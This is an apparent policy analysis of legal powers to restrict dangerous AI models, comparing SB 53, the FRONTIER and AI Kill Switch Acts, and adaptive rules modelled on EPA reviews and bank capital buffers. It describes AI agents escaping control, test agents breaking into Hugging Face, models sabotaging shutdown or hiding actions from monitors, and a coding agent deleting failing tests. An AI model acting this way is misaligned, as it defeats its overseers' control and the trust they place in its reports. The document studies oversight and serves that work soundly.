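California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue must publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The office must review each report and can send it to the governor, the legislature or other agencies.

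Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, such as a late report or a developer's failure to follow its own published plan. But if a developer reports on time, follows its plan and describes something alarming, the law gives no official the power to order further tests or a pause. California could suspend Cruise because the company needed a permit to put driverless cars on the road, but an AI developer needs no such permit to release a model.

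The office may not learn of the alarming event. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. None of the seventy escapes in the invented case would qualify on that ground. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage.

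New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The department's experience should help the office interpret what developers tell it, but the law, like California's, relies on disclosure and reporting.

Illinois's SB 315 requires a yearly independent audit of whether developers follow their safeguards, starting in 2028. An audit could reveal that a developer has dropped a promised test, and the state could then act on the breach. An audit would help less if the developer had kept every promise but its safeguards were still too weak.

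### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Unlike these states' reporting duties, Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Secretary would first have to find that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The bill, H.R. 9925, defines a catastrophe using the same figures as California. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of several things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. Section 8 therefore contains a threshold, but officials would apply it to predicted harm. They could act before anyone had died if they could foresee a "material" risk of more than 50 deaths.

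This leaves out some dangers worth preventing. The Secretary could not use section 8 to restrict an agent that was certain to cause $900 million in damage, even if a restriction costing $50 million would prevent it. Nor would section 8 cover a thousand separate incidents costing $5 million each, because no single one comes near $1 billion.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which leaves unclear whether the risk or the catastrophe must be close. Read literally, the definition requires the risk to exist now, but the catastrophe may be years away. Forty escapes in a quarter could then be enough, if officials could show that the escapes made a disaster foreseeable. But a court might give "imminent" its ordinary meaning and require the disaster itself to be close, much as the Fifth Circuit counted only six months of harm from asbestos.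 Congress could settle this by defining imminence by how long a remedy takes, as it did for surface mines.

### How an order would work

The Secretary could start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. Before the order was issued, the developer would normally get notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. If the danger left no time for this, the Secretary would have to explain why in writing. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it.

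The developer would then have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. A provisional order would last at most 45 days and would lapse no later than a week after the hearing decision. If the developer asked for a hearing on the first day, the order would therefore lapse within 37 days. The Secretary could not issue another order on the same facts.

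A final order would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, but each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts. Each order would have to state the criteria for ending it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once those criteria were met or the imminent risk had passed. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful breach could lead to ten years in prison.

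Under section 8, Commerce would have had to state its reasons for the June order against Anthropic and the criteria for lifting it. Then, before the hearing, it would have had to hand over all the information it relied on. It could also have restricted particular uses, such as cybersecurity work, and left the model available for other uses.

At the hearing, the government would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define that phrase, and the Secretary would choose the hearing officer. California's Cruise procedure had the same weakness.

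Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except to hear claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse instead, no judge would examine the evidence. The June order lasted 18 days, so a suspension of the same length could begin and end without judicial review. At the $200 million per 30 days assumed earlier, a full 45-day suspension would cost a developer $300 million. The developer might argue that such a suspension breaches the requirement of a prompt hearing in *Barry v. Barchi*, although it would at least be entitled to an administrative decision within the 45 days if it asked for a hearing immediately.

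The bill also discourages the Secretary from publishing methods for judging risk, because officials must normally apply any published methods in a written technical assessment before a final order. They have no such duty if the Secretary has published none. After FSOC's loss to MetLife, an agency might well prefer to publish less.

### What the exclusivity clause would prevent

Section 8 would be the only provision that any federal official, including the president, could use to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If an official tried to use another law, the developer could ask a court to block the attempt. This addresses a complaint about 2026, when officials could choose whichever statute was easiest to use.

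But whether the clause applies depends on the reason officials give. Lutnick based the June order on foreign military intelligence and emerging technology, and a future Secretary could do the same without mentioning catastrophe. An official who called a danger catastrophic and imminent would have to write findings, hold a hearing and notify Congress within three days, while one who described it as smaller or of a different kind could still use export controls with few procedural duties. The procedure would therefore be stricter for the danger that most needs a fast response, which would give officials a reason to describe it as something else.

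The opposite risk is that the clause blocks a legitimate response. If an AI agent were attacking a power grid, several agencies might have relevant powers, but a developer could argue that any restriction on the model had to go through Commerce. Provisional orders would reduce the delay this causes, since the Secretary could issue one without waiting for a technical assessment.

### Weak safeguards without an emergency

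Most warning signs will not amount to an imminent catastrophe. For those, the FRONTIER Act as introduced relies on independent verification organisations, private firms that the Commerce Department would license to inspect developers. Only "very large" developers would have to hire one, meaning those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years.

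The verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to describe its planned response, and the verifier another seven to give an opinion on whether the plan was adequate. The government would then receive a report. Commerce could also demand an extra assessment at any time, including after an incident, without first determining that there was an emergency.

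However, the bill does not expressly require the developer to make the recommended corrections. A verifier could report every six months that the same safeguards were inadequate, and Commerce could do little about them unless the risk became imminent. The attorney general could go to court if the developer breached its own published plan, but the developer could follow a weak plan without breaching it. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the verification model and supports the bill, asked for tools to act "upstream" before a catastrophe is imminent.

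The bill's test of adequacy is also fairly easy to pass, because safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with $30 billion in expected benefits and a 10% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster would pass, since its expected loss is only $10 billion. A $100 million safeguard that halved the risk would save an expected $5 billion, but the developer could pass without it. A better test would compare the cost of each additional safeguard with the harm it prevents, as the formula p × e × L > C does for an official's order.

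On 19 November, Representative Lori Trahan, the bill's lead Democrat, outlined changes that would address part of this. According to Broadband Breakfast, the changes would let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, and an Office of AI Security within Commerce would oversee the work. The scope of this power would depend largely on how the bill defines "inadequate". If the revised bill keeps the current test of benefits against risk, the power would not cover the $100 million safeguard. Trahan had not published the text by late November.

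### Objections to the FRONTIER Act and its prospects

The most heated dispute is over the powers of the states. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could request the federal reports and sue over some violations, but they could not issue emergency orders.

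Supporters of a single federal system can point out that a developer would not have to report the same escape to several offices under different definitions. But having several offices provides some protection if one chooses not to act. If Commerce ignored a rising number of incidents, a state with its own reporting law and staff might not. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called the bill's parent draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but argued that Congress should not pass it without narrower limits on the states and somewhat stronger federal powers.

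The November outline would let states keep stricter laws and would override only weaker ones. Trahan may lose her main partner, Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, over this. The *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that he had not signed on to the changes and that she might go ahead without him.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the original bill on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as referred to two House committees. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. The bill was still a proposal at the start of December, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan legislation but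 expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

A shorter bill, H.R. 9917, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA. The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. A dangerous test result or a worrying trend would not be enough without such an incident. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes the power more broadly, as covering models that the government considers too dangerous.

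Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. An incident can also be covered without harming anyone, such as when an AI system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down, conceals its capabilities or actions from a monitoring mechanism, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend (a "loss-of-control scenario").

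Read literally, that last definition covers even minor incidents. A coding agent told to fix a program might delete the failing tests instead of fixing the code. It would have pursued a goal nobody intended, although it might only waste ten minutes of an engineer's time. The bill requires any order to be proportionate to the incident, which should rule out a shutdown in such a case. But incidents this minor may happen every day, so the Secretary could often find grounds for some kind of order. In practice, this apparent trigger would leave officials with wide discretion.

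The bill is clearer about which companies and systems it covers, but one phrase is ambiguous. Training the system must have used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices, and the company must offer the system to others. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase refers to each system separately, a new model would be exempt at first. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so the model had no revenue in 2025 and, under this reading, the bill could not have covered it until 2027. Reading the phrase to mean all of a company's large AI systems would avoid this, and Congress could easily specify that meaning.

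Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, cut off users or suspend particular accounts. The Secretary could also require them to prepare milder measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability or switching customers to an earlier version. This preparation would make early action less disruptive. For example, a hospital that could switch to last year's agent within an hour would lose far less from an order than one with no substitute.

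The bill is less specific about how an order would end. It sets no time limit on the order and does not require the Secretary to renew or lift it. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and the Secretary would have five days to answer, but silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. It could reach a judge earlier than under the FRONTIER Act, but would have no right to a hearing before the order or to see the evidence soon afterwards. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, and other violations $2 million a day.

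The bill would let officials subpoena testimony and documents, which would help them find out whether a series of reports came from a worsening danger or from better monitoring. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, provides for reports and assessments but no general subpoena power, so officials would depend more on what developers and verifiers chose to include.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. In late November their bill was in the Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). House Democrats had just elected him to their fourth-highest post, which may help the bill if he has to reintroduce it.

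### Who must respond to a signal?

The table compares the powers directly. Both bills appear as their sponsors introduced them in July.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | European Commission | No official can restrict a model under this law | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Finding | A restriction is "necessary and appropriate"; an order to reduce a risk needs serious concern after a test | None | Imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident has occurred |
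| Measures | Designation, demands for information, tests, risk reduction, restriction or recall | Reviewing reports and sharing them | Suspending or restricting development, release or internal use | Proportionate action, up to a shutdown |
| Duration | No fixed limit | Not applicable | Up to 45 days, then renewable 90-day periods | No fixed limit |
| Review | A hearing first unless urgent, then EU courts | Not applicable | An administrative hearing on request; courts only after a final order | Reconsideration by the Secretary; a federal appeals court |
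| Duty to respond to a signal | None to act on an alert | Officials must review developers' reports | Officials must review developers' reports; verifiers must refer imminent risks within 72 hours | None |

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to requiring a decision. If a verifier concludes that a model's poor safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier would have to refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says the referral is for "consideration" of an emergency order. But the Secretary would not have to decide or explain a refusal. Smaller developers would not need a verifier, so no one would have a duty to refer their models.

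The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers of covered models to let the National Security Agency (NSA) examine them before release. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Executive Order 14409 leaves such access voluntary.

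Officials who put off a decision past that deadline would lose the chance to attach conditions. But an agency with too few staff could also miss the deadline and let a dangerous model through. The review would take place before release or a substantial change to the model, so it would not oblige anyone to respond to later incident reports.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

In July 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were using an unreleased model in an internal OpenAI test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July.

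If the FRONTIER Act had been in force, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it had lost control of a model. If it learned enough on 20 July, the report would have been due on 23 July, the day the bill's sponsors introduced it. The duty covers internal use and applies even if no one is injured. But the bill never defines "loss of control", so OpenAI might have argued that a model told to attack computers had followed its instructions, but in the wrong place.

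An emergency order would have been harder to justify. The conduct the bill lists includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but the Secretary would also have had to show a material risk that a single such attack could seriously harm more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The break-in was good evidence that OpenAI's test environment could fail, but whether it was also evidence of a possible catastrophe depended on what else the agents could have reached and whether OpenAI had already contained them.

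Commerce could more easily have demanded an immediate assessment of OpenAI, which is large enough to need a verifier. Under Trahan's November outline, Commerce might also have been able to order OpenAI to fix its testing arrangements, even if it had not found that a catastrophe was imminent. Neither version would have required officials to take either step.

The AI Kill Switch Act was introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, but it might not have applied to that incident. The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast points out that the break-in began inside such a test. Homeland Security could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which another company's computers plainly are not. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could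 argue that this phrase covers the whole episode.

Another problem is that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. OpenAI was not selling the unreleased model, so it would have had no duty to report the break-in, and Homeland Security could not have ordered a shutdown because of that model. The department would have had a better case if the agents had also used a model already on sale. Otherwise, the bill would leave out some of the most capable systems while their developers are still learning how they behave. It would also leave out all seventy escapes in the invented case, since every one began in a test.

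The exclusion has a sensible purpose. Developers deliberately test for dangerous behaviour, and they might test less if finding it could lead to a shutdown. The drafters could protect those tests by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment. The law would then cover an agent that reached someone else's computers.

The break-in came about three weeks before the European Commission's enforcement powers began. Even with those powers, the Commission probably could not have acted on the unreleased model, because testing before release is exempt. If a model on sale in the EU was also involved, a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed would probably have called for the company to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. From August, the Commission could have treated the break-in as a reason to examine OpenAI's released models, which might share the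 same weaknesses, but it would not have been required to.

California's SB 53 was in force in July. Unless someone was hurt or the damage passed $1 billion, OpenAI had to report the break-in only if its agents had deceived the company in the way the law describes. That duty could have applied, because the law excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it, and a test of hacking ability is not obviously such a test. Even then, the Office of Emergency Services could only have reviewed the report and passed it on. New York's law was not yet in force, and Illinois's audits were more than a year away.

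The dates also show why reports from victims matter. Hugging Face made the attack public four days before OpenAI identified its agents as the likely source, and none of the developer's reporting deadlines could start until the developer knew. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report incidents too, but officials would have to review only the reports from developers, so they could leave one from Hugging Face unread.

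## Can rules be written to change as evidence arrives?

Lawmakers chose the compute thresholds in today's AI laws before most of the models that now exceed them existed. Officials with enough discretion can work around an outdated number, but lawmakers can also plan for the number to change. Under adaptive regulation, they write a rule to be revised as evidence arrives, either automatically or by a scheduled decision.

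McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, count a programme as planned adaptation only if the government has committed in advance to reconsider a policy from scratch and makes a systematic effort to gather new facts for that purpose. They examined 32 US initiatives, mostly in environment, health and safety, and found that five met both conditions. The five covered air pollution, aircraft safety, medicines, human nutrition and animal nutrition.

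More than half of the 32 programmes failed because the researchers could not confirm that anyone had carried them out, or because they made no substantive change. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Some of the remaining agencies changed rules without studying their effects. The highway safety agency published a series of reports on how its rules had worked, but its staff knew of no rule that had changed as a result. The search was informal and may have missed some programmes, but the highway agency's experience is a warning that a state with an AI law can collect incident reports for years without reconsidering what it requires of developers.

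### Formulas and scheduled decisions

A rule can adapt through automatic or discretionary adjustment, according to *Adaptive Regulation* (2019), Harvard Kennedy School's outline of a talk on work by Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener of Duke University. With automatic adjustment, lawmakers write a formula that changes the requirement whenever an indicator changes, as when tax brackets rise with inflation. With discretionary adjustment, the law sets a date for a review, and an official then decides whether to change the requirement. Prompt corrective action in banking uses neither method, because banks move between categories whose limits stay the same.

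Both forms need an indicator, a clock, a decision-maker and a way to reverse a change, but they need them in different ways:

| | Automatic | Discretionary |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Lawmakers must choose it in advance | Officials can add new measures at each review |
| Clock | A date for applying the formula | A deadline for a new decision |
| Decision-maker | Someone who measures the indicator | Someone who weighs the evidence |
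| Way to reverse | A formula that can ease the requirement as well as tighten it | A later review |

A formula works only as well as the indicator it uses. In the invented case of the escaping AI agents, suppose a rule requires developers to check one in every 1,000 agent runs for escapes, and doubles that share whenever reported escapes double. More checking finds more escapes, so the requirement could keep rising even if the agents behaved as before. A formula based on escapes per checked run would avoid this.

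### Five-yearly reviews of air quality

The air-pollution programme is probably the most developed of the five that McCray and his co-authors found. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits on six common air pollutants, including fine particles and carbon monoxide. In 1977, Congress told the agency to review each limit by the end of 1980 and every five years after that. The limits must protect public health with an adequate margin of safety, and the EPA may not consider cost when it sets them.

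Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Periodic Review of Agency Regulation*, a draft report for a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, describe the steps:

1. The EPA publishes a plan that identifies the questions for the review.
2. It compiles the research published since the last review.
3. It estimates people's exposure to the pollutant and the resulting risk.
4. Its staff set out options for the head of the agency.
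5. The head of the agency proposes to keep or change the limit, and the EPA goes through the ordinary process for making a rule.

The public and an independent scientific committee can comment during the process. Every five years, the committee must also recommend any changes it thinks appropriate.

The EPA has often missed the five-year deadline. McCray and colleagues report that several reviews began only after lawsuits led to court orders, and Bennear and Wiener found that litigation had often forced the agency to do what the statute required. Between 1980 and 2009, the EPA changed its particle standard three times, or about once a decade. A review can end without a change, so the number of changes does not show how many deadlines the agency missed.

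Lawsuits were therefore part of how the programme worked. A judge can enforce a fixed date, but an agency told to review a rule "from time to time" can nearly always say that the time has not come. However, a court order cannot supply staff or data. The EPA must also review its standards for toxic air pollutants every eight years. It issued a standard for pulp and paper mills in 1998 and revised it in 2012, after some litigation. It issued one for landfills in 2003 and planned to revise it in March 2020. Government auditors found in 2006 that the toxic pollutant programme had too little money and too little information about how well its standards worked.

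The late reviews of the six common pollutants still changed policy. The EPA tightened some limits, relaxed others, and changed which particles it measured. Early rules targeted visible smoke and covered all suspended particles. When studies linked the worst health effects to smaller particles, the EPA switched to those under 10 micrometres across, and later added a limit for those under 2.5. Congress paid for more research than the EPA had requested, and a ten-year programme was designed to answer the questions the next reviews would face.

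The White House budget office attributed about three-quarters of the measured benefits of federal regulation to clean air rules, and one analyst credited particle control with 90% of those benefits. Together, these estimates imply that particle control produced about two-thirds of the measured benefits of all federal regulation, although the uncertainty is very large. Nobody can show that, without scheduled reviews, the EPA would have kept measuring smoke. But the reviews gave scientists and their funders a reason to study a question that officials might otherwise have considered closed.

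### How often to review a rule

Congress often leaves the timing vague. At least 20 US statutes require reviews every set number of years, and at least 20 more require them "periodically" or "from time to time". One law on renewable fuels requires the EPA to conduct periodic reviews without specifying how often or when the first is due, and refers to a subsection that does not exist. Bennear and Wiener interviewed agency staff and found that agencies were more likely to carry out reviews when a statute required them at a clear interval, as summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (2021). But the statutes that set an interval rarely include a reason for choosing, for example, five years rather than two or ten.

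Bennear and Wiener argue that reviews should come more often when conditions change quickly, and less often when each review costs a lot. A simple model shows how the two considerations combine. Let K be the cost of a review, including the cost to companies of adjusting to a new rule, and T the number of years between reviews. Suppose an outdated rule does more harm as it ages, with the yearly harm growing by g each year. Finally, let D be the time between gathering the evidence and putting the new rule into force. The evidence behind the rule is then D years old when the rule takes effect and D + T years old when the next one replaces it, so the average yearly cost is

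K/T + g × (D + T/2)

The average yearly cost of reviews and of harm from an outdated rule is lowest when the interval between reviews is T = √(2K/g), where K is the cost of a review and g is the amount by which the yearly harm grows each year. If a review costs $10 million and the yearly harm grows by $5 million each year, the best interval is two years. If faster technological change makes the harm grow four times as quickly, the best interval falls to one year.

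The delay D does not affect the best interval between reviews, but it can add a lot to the total cost. With a two-year interval, the reviews cost $5 million a year, and letting the rule become outdated between them costs another $5 million. If each revision takes two years, the delay adds $10 million a year and doubles the total. An agency that reviews its rules on time but revises them slowly may therefore gain more from faster revisions than from more frequent reviews.

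### Who can move an AI threshold?

Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold by a delegated act, which does not require a new law. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. Like the EPA with particles, it can therefore change what it measures as well as the threshold. But Article 51(3) sets no deadline for the Commission to consider a change.

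The Act also contains a definition that changes without being amended. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, points out that the Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. As those models improve, the standard rises, and a developer above the compute threshold can argue that its model no longer meets it. This keeps the category small, but a model that could help someone attack a power grid is no less dangerous after a rival releases a better one.

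California's SB 53 requires a yearly reassessment, according to Maldonado, but its 10²⁶ threshold is in the statute, so only the legislature can change it. The vetoed SB 1047 went further. LawAI explains that it would have let a state agency set a new compute threshold from January 2027, with the old one staying in force until the agency acted. Its $100 million cost floor, however, could have been changed only by a new law. As computing became cheaper, more and more models above the compute threshold would have fallen below the cost floor, and the law would not have covered them.

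One criticism of the FRONTIER Act is that officials could raise its 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. Raising it would help as more models cross it. No model had crossed 10²⁶ when the US government first used that figure in 2023. The first did so in February 2025, and Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above it by 2027. A higher threshold would let officials concentrate on fewer of them, and a promise never to lower it would reassure small developers that the law will not suddenly cover them.

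But a power only to raise the threshold cannot deal with models that become dangerous on less compute, through distillation or more efficient training. The bill's emergency power covers only models above the 10²⁶ compute threshold, so if the same definition governs both powers, each increase would also put more models beyond the reach of an emergency order.

Whether the threshold should go up or down depends on its purpose. It should rise as training runs grow if lawmakers want to cover a handful of leading developers, but fall as training becomes more efficient if they want to cover every model above a certain level of danger. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halved every year, a formula that held capability constant would lower a 10²⁶ threshold to 2.5 × 10²⁵ after two years, and the law would cover many more models. Lawmakers have to choose between these purposes before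 they can write a formula, whereas leaving the threshold to a scheduled review would leave that choice to officials.

Maldonado wants Congress to direct CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. However, LawAI notes that developers generally cannot measure a model's capabilities until they have trained it, so such a definition could govern release but would be hard to apply to training.

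### Revising a rule while AI changes

Even an agency with the power to change a threshold needs time to do so. A US agency must normally publish a proposal, take comments, answer them and wait at least 30 to 60 days before the new rule takes effect. LawAI estimates that it takes several months to several years to get from proposal to final rule. White House review of important rules typically adds several months.

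AI capabilities can change a great deal while a rule is being revised. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months, including one the UK AI Security Institute published in May 2026, which uses tasks that models complete 80% of the time. If the length doubles every four months, it grows eightfold during a one-year revision and 64-fold during a two-year one. The danger need not grow at the same rate, but officials who start with current evidence may finish with a rule for models that nobody uses any more.

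A formula could keep up with new evidence only if its indicator remained reliable. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and one of Anthropic's models had already reached at least that level. If a law had tied its requirements to METR's measure, the formula would have begun to fail when the most capable models arrived.

US export controls on supercomputers failed in a similar way. In the 1990s, officials defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform each second. Ordinary computers soon passed the threshold, and the government had to keep raising it. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were, in LawAI's words, "ineffective at best".

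Congress could speed up revisions by setting a deadline for the final rule or shortening the comment period. Agencies can also skip some steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on selling AI chips to China. But comments can reveal mistakes that a faster process might miss. Congress would also have to give agencies broad enough power to revise rules. Courts no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an unclear law, so permission to update a compute threshold might not let officials replace compute with a better measure.

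### Can companies plan around a moving rule?

A rule that changes is harder to plan for, and companies may delay complying if they hope officials will soon relax it. McCray and colleagues suspect that many companies would prefer a poor rule to a changing one. Scheduled reviews can also revive the flood plain problem if a developer gets its agents into enough hospitals before the next review.

Rules without a review schedule change too, as FSOC's guidance did when administrations changed. With a fixed review date, companies at least know when a change may come, and with a published formula they know how large it will be. Lawmakers can also limit what a review may reopen. They could let officials change which tests an agent must pass before hospitals may use it, but not whether it must pass any. New thresholds could apply only to training runs that begin after a certain date. With these limits,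 most of the remaining uncertainty is about evidence nobody has yet, and a fixed rule would hide that uncertainty without reducing it.

Bennear and Wiener suggest that the prospect of a review can also make a rule easier to adopt, because opponents may accept it more readily if they know they can challenge it again later.

### Who does the review, and what if nobody does?

Agencies have little incentive to review their own rules, because a review takes staff away from new work and may show that the agency was wrong. In the most prominent cases that McCray and colleagues studied, the pressure to adapt came from outside the agency. ACUS's *Periodic Retrospective Review* (2021), which followed Bennear and Wiener's report, recommends that agencies consider planning reviews even where no statute requires them. Given these incentives and past cases, AI regulators are unlikely to review their rules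 reliably without a legal deadline.

A deadline works better if the law also determines what happens when officials miss it. Under SB 1047, the old threshold would have stayed in force. Similarly, the agencies that protect endangered species hold that a species stays on the list if its five-yearly review is late. Keeping the old rule makes sense when it still protects something, but an outdated compute threshold may protect very little. Lawmakers could instead have the threshold follow a formula unless officials decide otherwise by the deadline. The rule would then stay roughly up to date even if officials missed a review, and they could still override the formula if it stopped working.

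Companies may also try to shape the evidence. Under a formula based on escapes per run, a developer could lower the rate by having its agents do a million trivial tasks. A reviewer could notice this, but developers can also mislead reviewers by choosing which results to share.

All five programmes in the 2010 survey dealt with this partly by separating the people who assess the evidence from those who change the rule. For example, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes, while the FAA certifies aircraft. The board became fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed on DC-10s and critics said the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House had resisted its recommendations. It lets FAA staff help with some investigations but excludes them when it decides the probable cause. Authorities have carried out more than 80% of its recommendations. For the nutrition reviews,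 the National Academies do not let the agencies that pay for a study choose the panel or approve the report.

Separation would help AI regulators only if the independent experts had their own access to the evidence. A crash leaves wreckage that investigators can examine, but the records of an escaped agent are mostly on its developer's computers. The experts would also need steady funding. The nutrition reviews had taken place about every five years, but after core government support ended, each one depended on finding sponsors.

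### Dangers that arrive between reviews

Reviews held every year or every five years are too slow for a danger that appears next week. The Clean Air Act partly addresses this by letting the EPA review a limit early. The crash investigators don't wait for a scheduled review. They send a team after an accident and study near misses to find risks before anyone dies. Both arrangements allow evidence to be considered sooner, but any new rule still has to go through a process that takes months or years. A review could not have produced an order like the one against Fable 5 in a day, whether or not that order was justified.

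Adaptation also depends on being able to correct mistakes. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Making Good Use of Adaptive Management*, written about natural resources, advises against adaptive management when there is only one decision to make or the outcome is irreversible. Publishing a dangerous model's weights meets both conditions.

Adaptive rules therefore work best for signals that recur, that officials can measure consistently and that change slowly enough for the rules to be revised in time. Examples include a growing number of models above a compute threshold and a safety test that nearly every new model passes. Officials can also learn from several quarters of near misses that a reporting form omits something important, such as how many runs each developer made.

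Rules designed to adapt would only partly address the forty escapes in the invented case. A scheduled review could improve the reporting form and require more checks of agent runs. But if reported escapes keep doubling every quarter, and officials wait a year for the review and another year for the new rule, there will be 10,240 a quarter by the time the rule takes effect.

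## How can discretion be made both usable and restrained?

A scheduled review would come too late for the forty escapes in the hypothetical case, and the record of bank and nuclear regulators suggests that officials who are free to act sooner often don't. Several designs fall between a fixed trigger and full discretion. One is guided discretion, which bank regulators have used for years. Officials start from a published indicator and must explain any departure from it.

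### A formula that officials may overrule

The countercyclical capital buffer is extra capital that banks must hold when lending across the economy has grown dangerously fast. International bank regulators introduced it after the 2008 crisis, as part of the Basel III reforms. National officials normally set it somewhere between zero and 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and investments adjusted for risk. They raise the buffer in good years and cut it in a downturn so banks can absorb losses and keep lending.

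The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) gives officials a common starting point. They divide the total debt of households and businesses by the country's GDP and compare the result with its long-term trend. The difference, in percentage points, is the credit-to-GDP gap. The suggested buffer is zero if the gap is 2 points or less and 2.5% if it is 10 or more. In between, it rises in a straight line, which the Bundesbank's *Guide for the countercyclical capital buffer in Germany* gives as

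buffer (%) = 0.3125 × gap − 0.625

In the first quarter of 2006, private credit in the UK was 134.3% of GDP and its trend was 128.1%, a gap of 6.2 points. If the buffer had existed then, the formula would have suggested 0.3125 × 6.2 − 0.625, or about 1.3%. At that rate, a bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets would have had to hold another £1.3 billion of capital. The gap had first passed 2 points in the third quarter of 2004, three years before the banking crisis, so officials would have had time to act.

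The formula would have failed in Germany, where the gap was negative before the 2007 crisis. The committee attributes this to banks' exposures abroad. In Britain, the gap kept widening after the crisis began and reached 23.8 points in early 2009, partly because GDP was shrinking. Officials who followed the formula would have demanded the largest buffer just when banks needed to use it. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* accepts that many criticisms of the gap have merit, but defends it as a robust single indicator of growing financial weakness.

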